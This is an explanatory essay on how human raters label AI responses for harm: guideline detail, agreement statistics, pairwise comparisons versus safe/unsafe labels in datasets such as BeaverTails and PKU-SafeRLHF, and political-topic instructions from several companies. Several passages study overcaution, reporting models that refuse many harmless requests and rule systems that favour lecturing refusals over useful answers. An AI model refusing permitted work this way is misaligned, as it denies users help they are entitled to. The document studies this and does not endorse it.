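Under any of these instructions, most raters would probably reject response A, the message that threatens to tell the flatmate's boss about her addiction. The choice between B, the refusal with a lecture, and C, the firm demand for payment, depends much more on what the rater has read:

| Instruction | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Which response is more harmful?" | B | C might upset the flatmate, while B contains nothing that could hurt her |
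| Liu and colleagues' guidelines | B or C | Counting emotional harm to anyone involved favours B; preferring constructive outcomes favours C |
| Apple's manual | C, if the rater marks both responses "Not Harmful" | C gives the user a message to send, while B gives a lecture |
| Meta's standards | No clear choice | Both responses are probably acceptable |

Apple's manual can reverse the result of the one-line question because it separates harm from the other qualities of a response. If a rater decides that neither response is harmful, C can win by being more useful. But a rater who worries about the flatmate's distress could mark C "Maybe Harmful", and B would then win because harmlessness takes priority. Raters may disagree about whether C is harmful even after reading the whole manual.

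In one example in Meta's document, the assistant may respond to a request for a sexualised image of the singer Taylor Swift by instead producing a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Like C, this response replaces what the user wanted with something harmless. The example suggests that C is acceptable, but not that it is better than B.

### Whether detailed guidelines make raters agree

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes for instructions. Under descriptive instructions, raters express their own beliefs, so the labels work like a survey. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs this kind. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply one belief stated in the guidelines, which is what a company enforcing a harm policy needs. Neither is better in general, but the researchers warn against leaving the purpose unclear, because the labels then neither record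 people's beliefs in a usable way nor apply one belief consistently.

To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 UK raters to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
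| Control | The same question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here, P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often raters used each label. For the descriptive group, P is 0.739 and κ is 0.20, so Pₑ is about 0.67. Chance agreement is this high when raters use one of the two labels roughly four-fifths of the time. The group's 74% agreement is therefore only a little better than chance. For the group with detailed guidelines, Pₑ is about 0.71, and the observed agreement of 94% is far above it.

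The control group's result is more surprising. Its raters were given a definition of hate speech as abusive and targeting a protected group or its members, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who had no definition. They also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests they were still relying on their own views. Short guidelines like those of Liu and colleagues may therefore improve consistency less than hoped.

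The experiment probably shows a larger effect than a company would see on ordinary material, because the researchers used only posts that had divided earlier raters. The wording of the questions also differed slightly. Only the group with detailed guidelines was told to disregard their personal feelings, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction. Judging whether a post is hateful is also a different task from comparing two assistant responses.

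### Whether length or content makes the difference

Adding words to a definition doesn't necessarily help. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, a preregistered experiment by Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), 354 people in the United States rated news articles for four kinds of bias. Each kind had three definitions, based on different concepts from earlier research. Each definition had a short version and a long one, which added explanations and examples without changing the concept.

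The choice of concept affected the ratings for all four kinds of bias. On a scale from 1 to 6, "linguistic bias" averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The length of the definition made a clear difference only for linguistic bias, where it moved the average from 3.24 to 3.50. Agreement among people using the same definition was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35 for short definitions and 0.40 for long ones.

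The two experiments are compatible if guidelines improve agreement by deciding difficult cases. Wessel and colleagues deliberately wrote longer definitions that added no new decisions, while detailed guidelines for hate speech can specify how to label a reclaimed slur or a quotation. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Media bias may also be harder to define than hate speech.

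Recent work on safety labels shows that raters still need judgment to apply a written rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, raters saw the relevant rule and decided whether an item broke it. They matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for the simplest user requests but only 72.6% for responses, which the researchers had designed to be borderline. A model produced the labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

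*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes two raters who applied finished guidelines to posts from Bluesky, a social network. They agreed on every post in the safe set but disagreed 163 times on posts in the moderated set. Most of the disagreements in the study involved rude, intolerant or threatening content. The raters discussed 31 disagreements over randomly chosen posts. They resolved 21, improving the guidelines in the process, and a third person decided the other 10. So even people who know their guidelines well may disagree about whether a firm demand for money is a threat.

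### How examples influence what raters produce

Guidelines often include examples because examples are easier to follow than abstract definitions. But raters may copy features of the examples that the company never meant to recommend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that workers had written to test language models. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions. On average, that pattern appeared in about 73% of the examples and about 61% of the questions workers wrote.

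Both figures could be high because the pattern is a natural way to ask such questions. Parmar and colleagues tested this in a small experiment in which ten people wrote questions with and without examples. When the instructions included examples, 68% of questions about the duration of events began with "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't. On a second task, the share of questions using the examples' pattern also fell sharply without examples, from 32% to 8%.

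Models trained on these datasets did worse on other kinds of questions. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models averaged 55.9 on new questions of the same form and 42.2 on other questions.

These workers wrote questions and did not judge harm, so the study doesn't show that examples change people's moral verdicts. It applies more directly to red teaming, in which raters write harmful requests. If the instructions mention robbing a bank, raters may write many requests about robbery and few about quietly ruining a flatmate's reputation. Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples or showing each worker a different random selection. Adding more examples alone may not be enough, since several of the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples.

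### What agreement does and does not show

High agreement shows that raters are applying the same standard, but that standard may still be wrong. If a company told raters to mark every response that mentions money as harmful, they would agree almost perfectly, and C would fail every time.

If raters judge independently, an agreement rate of 93.72% is equally consistent with raters who are each right about 97% of the time and raters who are each right only about 3% of the time. A company needs evidence other than agreement to tell the two apart.

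Meta's standards show how this could happen. Two raters who followed the passages on conversations with children would have agreed that the example answers were acceptable, and Meta could have correctly taken their agreement as a sign that the instructions were clear. But the company still came to see the passages as a mistake, and it removed them only after a journalist asked about them.

Raw agreement can also be high because almost every item is easy. In *PairPref* (2026), which tests how assistants use remembered preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0, because such a result is almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a bad pair. The same could happen with safety labels if nearly all the responses were harmless.

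Low agreement is just as easy to misread. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Suppose a rater marks C as harmful when others don't. The rater may have misunderstood the task and judged the user's request, which asked for a threat, instead of the response. The guidelines may be unclear about whether a payment deadline is threatening. Or the rater may believe that people shouldn't put pressure on a flatmate who has an addiction. Better training can correct the misunderstanding, and clearer wording can settle whether a deadline is a threat, but guidelines can only overrule the rater's belief.

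A majority vote doesn't show which of these causes applies. Asking raters for their reasons costs money, and people's explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues therefore train a simple model to imitate each rater's labels, using a list of 483 concepts that a text might contain, such as ammunition. A company can compare these models to see which concepts lead one rater, but not another, to call a text unsafe. In tests on labels produced by language models, the method predicted more than 80% correctly.

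The researchers accept that unclear wording and differences in values often overlap. For example, someone who clarifies a rule about "offensive language" has to decide whether it covers quotations in a history lesson. The clarification will probably make raters more consistent, but whoever writes it is also taking a side in a moral disagreement.

### What detail costs

Companies that handle a lot of material have a practical reason to accept long guidelines. *CoPE* (2025) explains that specialist teams on large social media platforms can weigh unusual cases but work too slowly to see more than a tiny fraction of them. The platforms therefore give their frontline reviewers black-and-white rules and largely forbid them to use discretion. Rater guidelines serve a similar purpose when thousands of people label responses.

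But raters need time to learn a long manual and to consult it as they work. Röttger and colleagues recommend extra training for complex guidelines and enough time on each item for raters to look things up. Companies don't always provide that training or time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* recounts a Bloomberg investigation into people who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier assistant. Some reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour and had to work very quickly under complicated instructions.

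People also forget rules or overlook details, so DeepMind gave Sparrow's raters at most five rules per conversation. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image moderation, people judged pictures under written policies and were told to set aside their own preferences. They could still easily misjudge a picture when a small clause changed the correct answer. Raters using a manual with hundreds of pages have many more clauses to miss.

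Rater guidelines also change. Apple released three versions of its manual between September 2024 and January 2025, although Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) found no huge differences between them. But a rater for Google's Gemini told the Guardian that guidelines changed too rapidly to enforce consistently (reprinted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). If a company keeps labels from before and after a change, it trains its reward model on two standards at once.

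Detail can also make labels look more precise than they are. Meta's chainsaw rule is easy to apply, but that doesn't explain why the moral line should fall between threatening someone and attacking them. Apple's label "harmful" covers both encouraging suicide and content about Apple's own products. Someone who saw only the finished labels could mistake a company's brand concerns for a judgment about danger to users.

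A rule that raters can apply quickly may miss harm that depends on background knowledge. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a collection of posts that contain no slurs or calls for violence and look like ordinary comments on policy or culture, but were chosen because someone from the targeted group would plausibly understand them differently. The researchers ask raters to explain each judgment in at least 50 words and to rate how relevant their own identity or experience felt. If a company told raters to look only for explicit abuse, their judgments would not reflect that experience.

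### What openness costs

An open question about harm leaves raters to fill in details that the company may not realise it left out. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, points out that raters often have to assume whose safety they are judging. One rater may report whether an image disturbs them, and another whether it could harm the people it depicts. For the flatmate request, one rater might think only of the flatmate, while another also considers the user, who could face prosecution for blackmail. Both would label the response for "harm", and the labels would not show whose harm each rater had considered.

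Disagreement is also harder to interpret without a stated standard. When a company asks for raters' own beliefs, a disagreement may be a genuine difference in belief that it should keep or a careless error that it should discard. Röttger and colleagues add that reliably measuring what a population believes takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, but most of the datasets they reviewed had five or fewer.

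Röttger and colleagues say a visible standard is one of the main advantages of prescriptive guidelines, but outsiders see it only if the company publishes it. Apple and Meta treated the manuals described here as confidential, and journalists learned of their contents through leaks. The programmer Simon Willison understood why Meta had kept its document private, but he found the secrecy frustrating because such documents are some of the best available evidence of how assistants should behave (Willison, 2025, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*).

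## Comparing two responses against labelling each one safe or unsafe

When raters only compare two responses, their labels show which is worse but not whether either is fit to send to a user, even if the company has carefully defined harm. Several projects since 2023 have therefore also collected absolute safety labels, for which raters judge each response on its own.

### The missing zero point

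Suppose the assistant writes two versions of the threat to the flatmate. The harsh version names her addiction and gives the date when the user will phone her boss. The mild version says only that it would be a shame if her boss heard about her habits. Both are blackmail, but a rater who has to choose will probably mark the harsh one as more harmful.

A reward model might then give the mild version a score of 1 and the harsh version a score of −1. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant k to both leaves its prediction unchanged:

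(s₁ + k) − (s₂ + k) = s₁ − s₂

| Constant added | Mild version | Harsh version | Chance that a rater prefers the mild version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | −11 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.88 |

A developer who treated every positive score as acceptable would reject both notes in the top row, accept one in the middle row and accept both in the bottom row. All three sets of scores fit the raters' choices equally well, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help the developer choose between them. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A blackmail note could therefore score higher than a good recipe.

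Ordinary reinforcement learning can do without a zero point. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal assistant would give each response y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here, p₀(y) is the response's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all these values by the same factor, which cancels when the values are scaled to add up to 1. The assistant still learns which responses are better, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether the best response is good or is only the least harmful blackmail note the model could write.

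### Meta's sorted pairs

Meta added safety labels to its comparisons for Llama 2, a family of language models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, raters wrote a prompt, received two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. They also marked how strong their preference was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, it also recorded which responses were safe:

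| Preferred response | Other response | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

In 82% of these pairs, the two responses had the same label, so the labels alone would not have ranked one above the other. But in 35% of the pairs, the response that the reward model learned to score higher was unsafe, which comparisons alone would not have shown.

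The table has no row for pairs in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because Meta's researchers left such pairs out. They believed that the safer response would also be the one people preferred. That is often true, but a rater could reasonably prefer slightly risky advice to an insulting refusal, and the reward model could not learn from such a choice.

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might struggle to learn both. Each model also trained on some of the other's data. On the safety test set, the safety model matched raters' choices 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Accuracy varied much more with the strength of the raters' preference. The safety model matched their choices 94.3% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55.3%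 of the time when they had barely preferred it.

During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to produce an unsafe response, or if the score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. About 89% of the responses below this cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. Calculating these figures requires deciding which responses are unsafe, which comparisons alone don't do.

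If Meta had tagged the flatmate request, response C, the firm demand for payment, would get no credit for being useful, and response B, the refusal with a lecture, could win on safety alone. If the request had no tag and both responses scored above 0.15, the response with the higher score from the helpfulness model would win, probably C.

### Two rankings and a label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness for the same responses. The Peking University team worked with more than 70 raters in two stages.

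Raters first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. They labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They judged the request and the response together, so a response could be safe if it neutralised the risk in a harmful request. C might be labelled safe for this reason, because it turns a request for blackmail into a lawful demand.

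In the second stage, raters saw several responses to one prompt, along with their safety labels, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. In Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, raters had judged each pair on only one of these qualities. When raters judge the same pair on both, researchers can see where the two goals conflict and decide later how much weight to give each.

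The one fixed rule in the harmlessness ranking was that every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one. Raters could flag a label they thought was wrong, and the research team would check it.

In the larger of the two datasets they released, raters agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Corrected for chance agreement of about half, these figures are roughly 0.63 and 0.22. The gap is surprising because the fixed rule should have made the comparisons easier to agree on. Raters probably disagreed more on comparisons because many pairs were close. People can agree that two blackmail notes are both unsafe and still disagree about whether an open threat is worse than a sly one.

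### How a label fixes the zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used judgments of this kind to train two models. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, and gave more harmful responses a higher cost. For each pair of responses, the cost model's loss, which training tries to make small, is:

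loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the response the rater marked as more harmful, and C₂ is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if the rater labelled the corresponding response unsafe and −1 if safe. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

The first term is an ordinary comparison, which pushes C₁ above C₂. The other two terms push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below zero. If a rater labels both blackmail notes unsafe, both signs are +1, and the loss depends on where the two costs lie:

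| Cost of harsh note | Cost of mild note | Comparison term | Two sign terms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 4.36 |

The comparison term is the same in every row because the difference is always 2. The sign terms make the top row the best, where both notes have a positive cost. If the rater had labelled both notes safe, the signs would have been −1 and the bottom row would have been the best.

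Dai and colleagues explain the sign terms by imagining a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The chance that a response with cost C is more harmful than this one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). Labelling a response unsafe therefore amounts to judging it more harmful than the borderline response. Raters need a shared idea of where the border lies, which here came from the 14 categories.

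### A limit instead of a fixed trade-off

A developer with separate scores for help and harm still has to combine them. The simplest way is to subtract harm from helpfulness at a fixed rate:

combined score = R − νC

R is the reward, C is the cost, and ν is a number the developer chooses to set how heavily cost counts against reward. This weight stays the same however safe the assistant becomes, so if ν is large, the assistant keeps gaining from more cautious answers long after its responses have become acceptable.

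Dai and colleagues instead looked for the most helpful assistant whose harm stayed within a limit. They would have liked every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They therefore limited the average:

maximise the average reward, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower. A limit like this only makes sense if the costs have a fixed zero point. If the developer could add any constant to all the costs, an average of −3 could describe a very safe assistant or a dangerous one.

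To enforce the limit, the training process subtracts harm from helpfulness at a rate λ that changes as training goes on:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost + d)

The constant α controls how fast λ changes. In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost was 2 above the limit, the next value of λ would be e^0.08, or about 1.08. If it was 2 below the limit, λ would fall to about 0.92. The weight on harm therefore keeps growing while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once it is below, which leaves more room for helpfulness.

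A limit on the average cost still allows some bad responses. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, so an assistant could meet a limit of −3 while writing blackmail in one answer out of ten. A developer has to test how many harmful responses a given limit allows in practice.

### What the method achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, through three more rounds of training. Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final version's. They also found the final version more helpful. Its lead in Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, corresponds on the usual scale to winning about 89% of helpfulness comparisons and 80% of harmlessness comparisons against the original.

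The researchers also tried seven fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable rate.

Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. Researchers who checked a sample of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. This makes sense because raters giving an overall preference have to decide how much harm a useful answer can justify, and people differ on that. When the questions are separate, whoever sets the limit on harm makes that decision instead.

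These results are good evidence that the method worked on a small model in single-turn conversations. They are much weaker evidence about today's assistants, which are far more capable and hold long conversations.

### Categories and severity levels

The Peking University group later built a larger dataset with finer labels. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) labelled 265,000 prompt-response pairs using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons, including both separate rankings and overall preferences. Twenty-eight raters did the work with help from GPT-4.

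| Severity | Meaning | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or short-lived harm that people can deal with themselves | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, or limited harm to groups, that needs professional or government help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread and lasting harm to groups that needs national or international resources | 14% |

These levels measure the scale of a harm more than its seriousness for the victim. Moderate harm includes the death of individuals, while severe harm has to affect a group. Blackmailing one flatmate could therefore never count as severe, however cruel the message. In one worked example, the guidelines classify advice to beat up a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor harm.

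The agreement figures look high:

| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters and GPT-4 | 82.3% |
| Raters and researchers | 83.8% |
| Raters and quality control team | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 and researchers | 86.2% |
| Project manager and researchers | 88.2% |

But raters saw GPT-4's suggested label and its reasons before making their own decision. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of each batch, and the whole batch went back for relabelling if less than 80% of that sample passed, so raters who often disagreed with GPT-4 would have created extra work for themselves. The researchers added this help because earlier labels had been inconsistent even after extensive training. It probably did make the labels more consistent, but it also means the figures don't show how often people would agree if they judged independently.

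The researchers compared the cost model's scores with the dataset's human safety grades, where 3 or below counted as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, so the model's border between safe and unsafe was about the same as the graders'.

Models trained on the separate rankings also did better than models trained on overall preferences. With Llama 3, the model trained on separate rankings beat its starting point on harmlessness in 92.5% of comparisons, against 86.8% for the model trained on overall preferences. But the researchers used different training methods for the two kinds of data, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

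### What comparisons do better

Comparisons can rank responses that share a label. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines tell raters that two responses at the same severity level still differ in safety, and that they should normally pick the safer one. In one example, both responses explain how to steal classified information from a government database. Both count as severe, but the rater picked one as less harmful. Judgments like this help a model improve even when all its answers to a prompt are bad.

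The experiments suggest that this extra detail matters. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a classifier trained only to tell safe from unsafe, similar to Sparrow's rule model, harmlessness improved much less. Ji and colleagues ran a related test with 14 classifiers, one for each category. The assistant trained with the full cost model beat the original on harmlessness 82.57% of the time. The figure fell to 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 classifier scores, and to 59.07% when it was their average. This may be partly because a response that falls into several categories isn't necessarily worse than a response that falls into just one.

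Comparisons also don't require raters to share a threshold for harm. A strict rater may think any pressure on someone with an addiction is harmful, while a lenient one objects only to threats. They would label the firm demand differently, but both would rank it as less harmful than either blackmail note. A company could therefore combine their comparisons without deciding what counts as harmful. Raters in BeaverTails agreed less on comparisons than on labels, but this doesn't refute the point, since they had been given a common threshold and many of the pairs were probably close.

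### What absolute labels do better

A filter that checks an assistant's answer before the user sees it has only one response to judge, so it needs a threshold. Safe and unsafe labels provide examples on both sides of that threshold. The filter trained on PKU-SafeRLHF classified 93% of prompt-response pairs correctly and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. It was less reliable at judging severity, correctly identifying only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones, so a company that wanted to block severe harm and only warn about minor harm would often take the wrong action.

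Labelling each response also lets researchers count failures. Dai and colleagues could report that unsafe responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% because raters had judged each response alone. The Elo ratings couldn't have shown this, because a model can win most harmlessness comparisons against a worse predecessor while half its own answers are still unsafe.

An outsider can also challenge a label more easily than a comparison. If a company labels the mild blackmail note safe, a critic can ask why the violence category, which in PKU-SafeRLHF includes intimidation, doesn't apply.

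### Where company policy enters

With absolute labels, the categories and the threshold determine much of the policy. PKU-SafeRLHF includes psychological harm as a category, and its examples of minor cases include everyday anxiety. A firm demand for money could easily make someone anxious, so a rater who took the category literally could label C unsafe, although the guidelines warn against stretching the consequences too far. If the BeaverTails ranking rule also applied, the rater would then have to rank B above C for harmlessness, whatever they thought of the lecture.

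The severity levels also contain judgments that people can dispute. The guidelines classify a plan to organise protests with fake accounts and partly misleading claims as moderate harm, a level above the beating with the iron rod. Many people would reverse that order. Because the researchers published their guidelines, readers can see the judgment and object to it.

Policy is harder to see in comparisons than in safe or unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues kept about 70 of 200 candidate raters, those who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. They then sampled at least 10% of each batch and again required 90% agreement. Meta removed the pairs in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response. Someone who saw only the finished comparisons might take them for the raters' own preferences, although the researchers' standards had shaped them.

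Separate judgments also require a policy decision about how much harm to allow. Meta made this decision through its prompt tags and its cutoff of 0.15, and Dai and colleagues made it through their limit on average cost, but the raters chose neither number.

### Comparisons built from written verdicts

A company could also generate the comparisons from its written policy. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) tests a system that does this and records each step. Despite its title, the paper does not audit an existing set of human judgments.

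A language model first answers simple questions about the prompt and the response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the system produces no comparison. It produced comparisons for 465 of 481 pairs. Anyone who disagrees with a result can check whether it came from a wrong answer about the text, a bad rule or the ranking of the verdicts.

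To see how much the method mattered, Lyu and Rahmani also asked the same language model to choose a verdict directly. The two methods produced different preferences for 93 (21%) of the 443 pairs where both gave one. A model trained on the rule-based comparisons refused 40.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on the direct verdicts. Both refused about 85% of toxic requests. The rules reduced needless refusals somewhat in this small experiment, but the rate was still high.

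A recorded decision can also rest on a mistake. Six people checked the language model's answers about 200 prompts. On whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, the model matched their most common answer only 76% of the time. In all 43 errors, the model answered yes when their most common answer was no. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can cause a reasonable answer to be counted as harmful compliance.

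Such rules can also fail to distinguish a safe alternative from dangerous help, as the flatmate request shows. Suppose the language model classifies the request as concerning illegal activity and seeking a specific method. The refusal then counts as justified, while the firm demand and both blackmail notes count as harmful compliance. The system would rank the refusal above all three messages and produce no comparison between the firm demand and the blackmail. A rater asked to compare them would probably have seen the difference at once.

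## What raters are told about politics and culture-war topics

If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, a rater who picks the answer they agree with teaches the assistant to take a side. Several companies have therefore written separate instructions for political questions. OpenAI published some of its instructions in 2023, and journalists later obtained others from xAI, Surge AI, Apple and a Google contractor.

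### OpenAI's "culture war" instructions

In February 2023, OpenAI responded to an argument about whether ChatGPT was "woke" by publishing *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* along with part of its rater guidelines. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, right-wing news outlets had complained that ChatGPT refused to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. They also objected to its claim that using a racial slur was never permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb.

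The extract carried the date July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI updated the guidelines that December, drawing on what it had learned from the launch, as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*. A passage on "culture war" topics named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. On such topics, raters were to favour responses that:

- offered to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements
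- broke politically loaded questions into simpler requests for information
- provided an argument for a position when the user asked for one, unless it was inflammatory or dangerous
- did not side with a party or judge one group as good or bad

"Inflammatory or dangerous" meant promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. The assistant could describe other people's arguments for these things but was not to argue for them in its own voice. If a user asked for an argument in favour of fossil fuels, the assistant was to write one "without qualifiers".

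The same guidelines ruled out hateful content and attempts to influence the political process, which left raters with some hard decisions. If a user asked for an essay against gay marriage a week before a referendum, a rater could treat it as an ordinary argument, hate speech or political influence, and the guidelines would allow the essay only in the first case.

OpenAI also told raters not to favour any political group, and it called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". That description fits the fossil fuel refusals if the instruction to write the essay was already in place, but it fits less well if the instructions themselves are biased. Some climate campaigners would say that fossil fuels have also led to massive loss of life, so by OpenAI's definition the assistant shouldn't argue for them. OpenAI had decided otherwise, and a rater who followed the instructions would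 have passed that decision on to the model.

Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave*, wanted to know more about OpenAI's methods and was less interested in its intentions. OpenAI did explain in its post that it met its raters weekly to answer questions. Some of its guidance was as general as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", so much must have depended on what it told raters in those meetings.

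### How the Model Spec treats contested questions

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec covers the same subjects in more detail. OpenAI wants the assistant to answer factual questions from the best evidence. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It also shouldn't invent a debate where there isn't one, so if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes.

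Under the Spec, the assistant should also argue for almost any position on request. In one example, the assistant writes a case for Stalin as a good leader, with a reminder that his regime caused millions of deaths. A rater following the 2022 instructions might well have rejected that essay.

OpenAI has also changed its position on avoiding subjects. In 2023, Kopytoff described the aim as avoiding controversy or giving facts instead of opinions. The Spec now calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that silence supports the accepted account of events. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI says it wants to help people reason and reach conclusions for themselves.

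A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user might not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't allow outside developers to introduce biases that would stop users from forming an informed opinion. A rater judging a one-sided answer would therefore need to know which product it came from.

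### xAI's search for "woke ideology"

Other instructions assume that models already lean to one side. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to train raters, whom it calls "AI tutors", for its chatbot Grok. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* says xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told raters to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

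The instruction about false balance is close to OpenAI's rule against inventing a debate. The search for "woke ideology" is more partisan because it names only one side's errors. Suppose Grok writes 100 misleading responses that favour the left and 100 that favour the right. Raters watching for the left-wing ones might catch 80 of those and only 50 of the others. Even if every error they flag is real, the reward model would learn to penalise misleading answers less when they lean right.

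Defenders could reply that a model trained on internet text already leans left, so raters should look harder for errors in that direction. This is reasonable if someone has measured the lean. But raters also need to know when they have corrected enough, and they can't learn that from an instruction that names only one kind of error.

### Jokes, essays and repeated slurs

In July 2025, Inc. magazine reported on safety guidelines it had found from Surge AI, a company that hires raters for AI developers. The guidelines were last updated in July 2024. According to Futurism, they say a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing all gay people of forcing a "gay agenda" on everyone else, but should tell a good joke about gay people if asked, as long as the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk of harm.

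The distinction makes sense because the essay would present a hostile claim about a whole group as true, while a joke can be affectionate. But the line depends on what the rater finds insulting, and gay people themselves disagree about that. The essay is also hard to classify. Someone could ask for an argument against teaching children about homosexuality without using the phrase "gay agenda", and many voters would see that argument as an ordinary political opinion.

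Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old, purely for internal research, and deliberately provocative in its examples. But it had been updated only a year before the report, so "several years old" can at best describe when it was first written. If Surge used it only for research, it is still evidence of how the company thought about these cases, but weaker evidence of what its raters did for customers.

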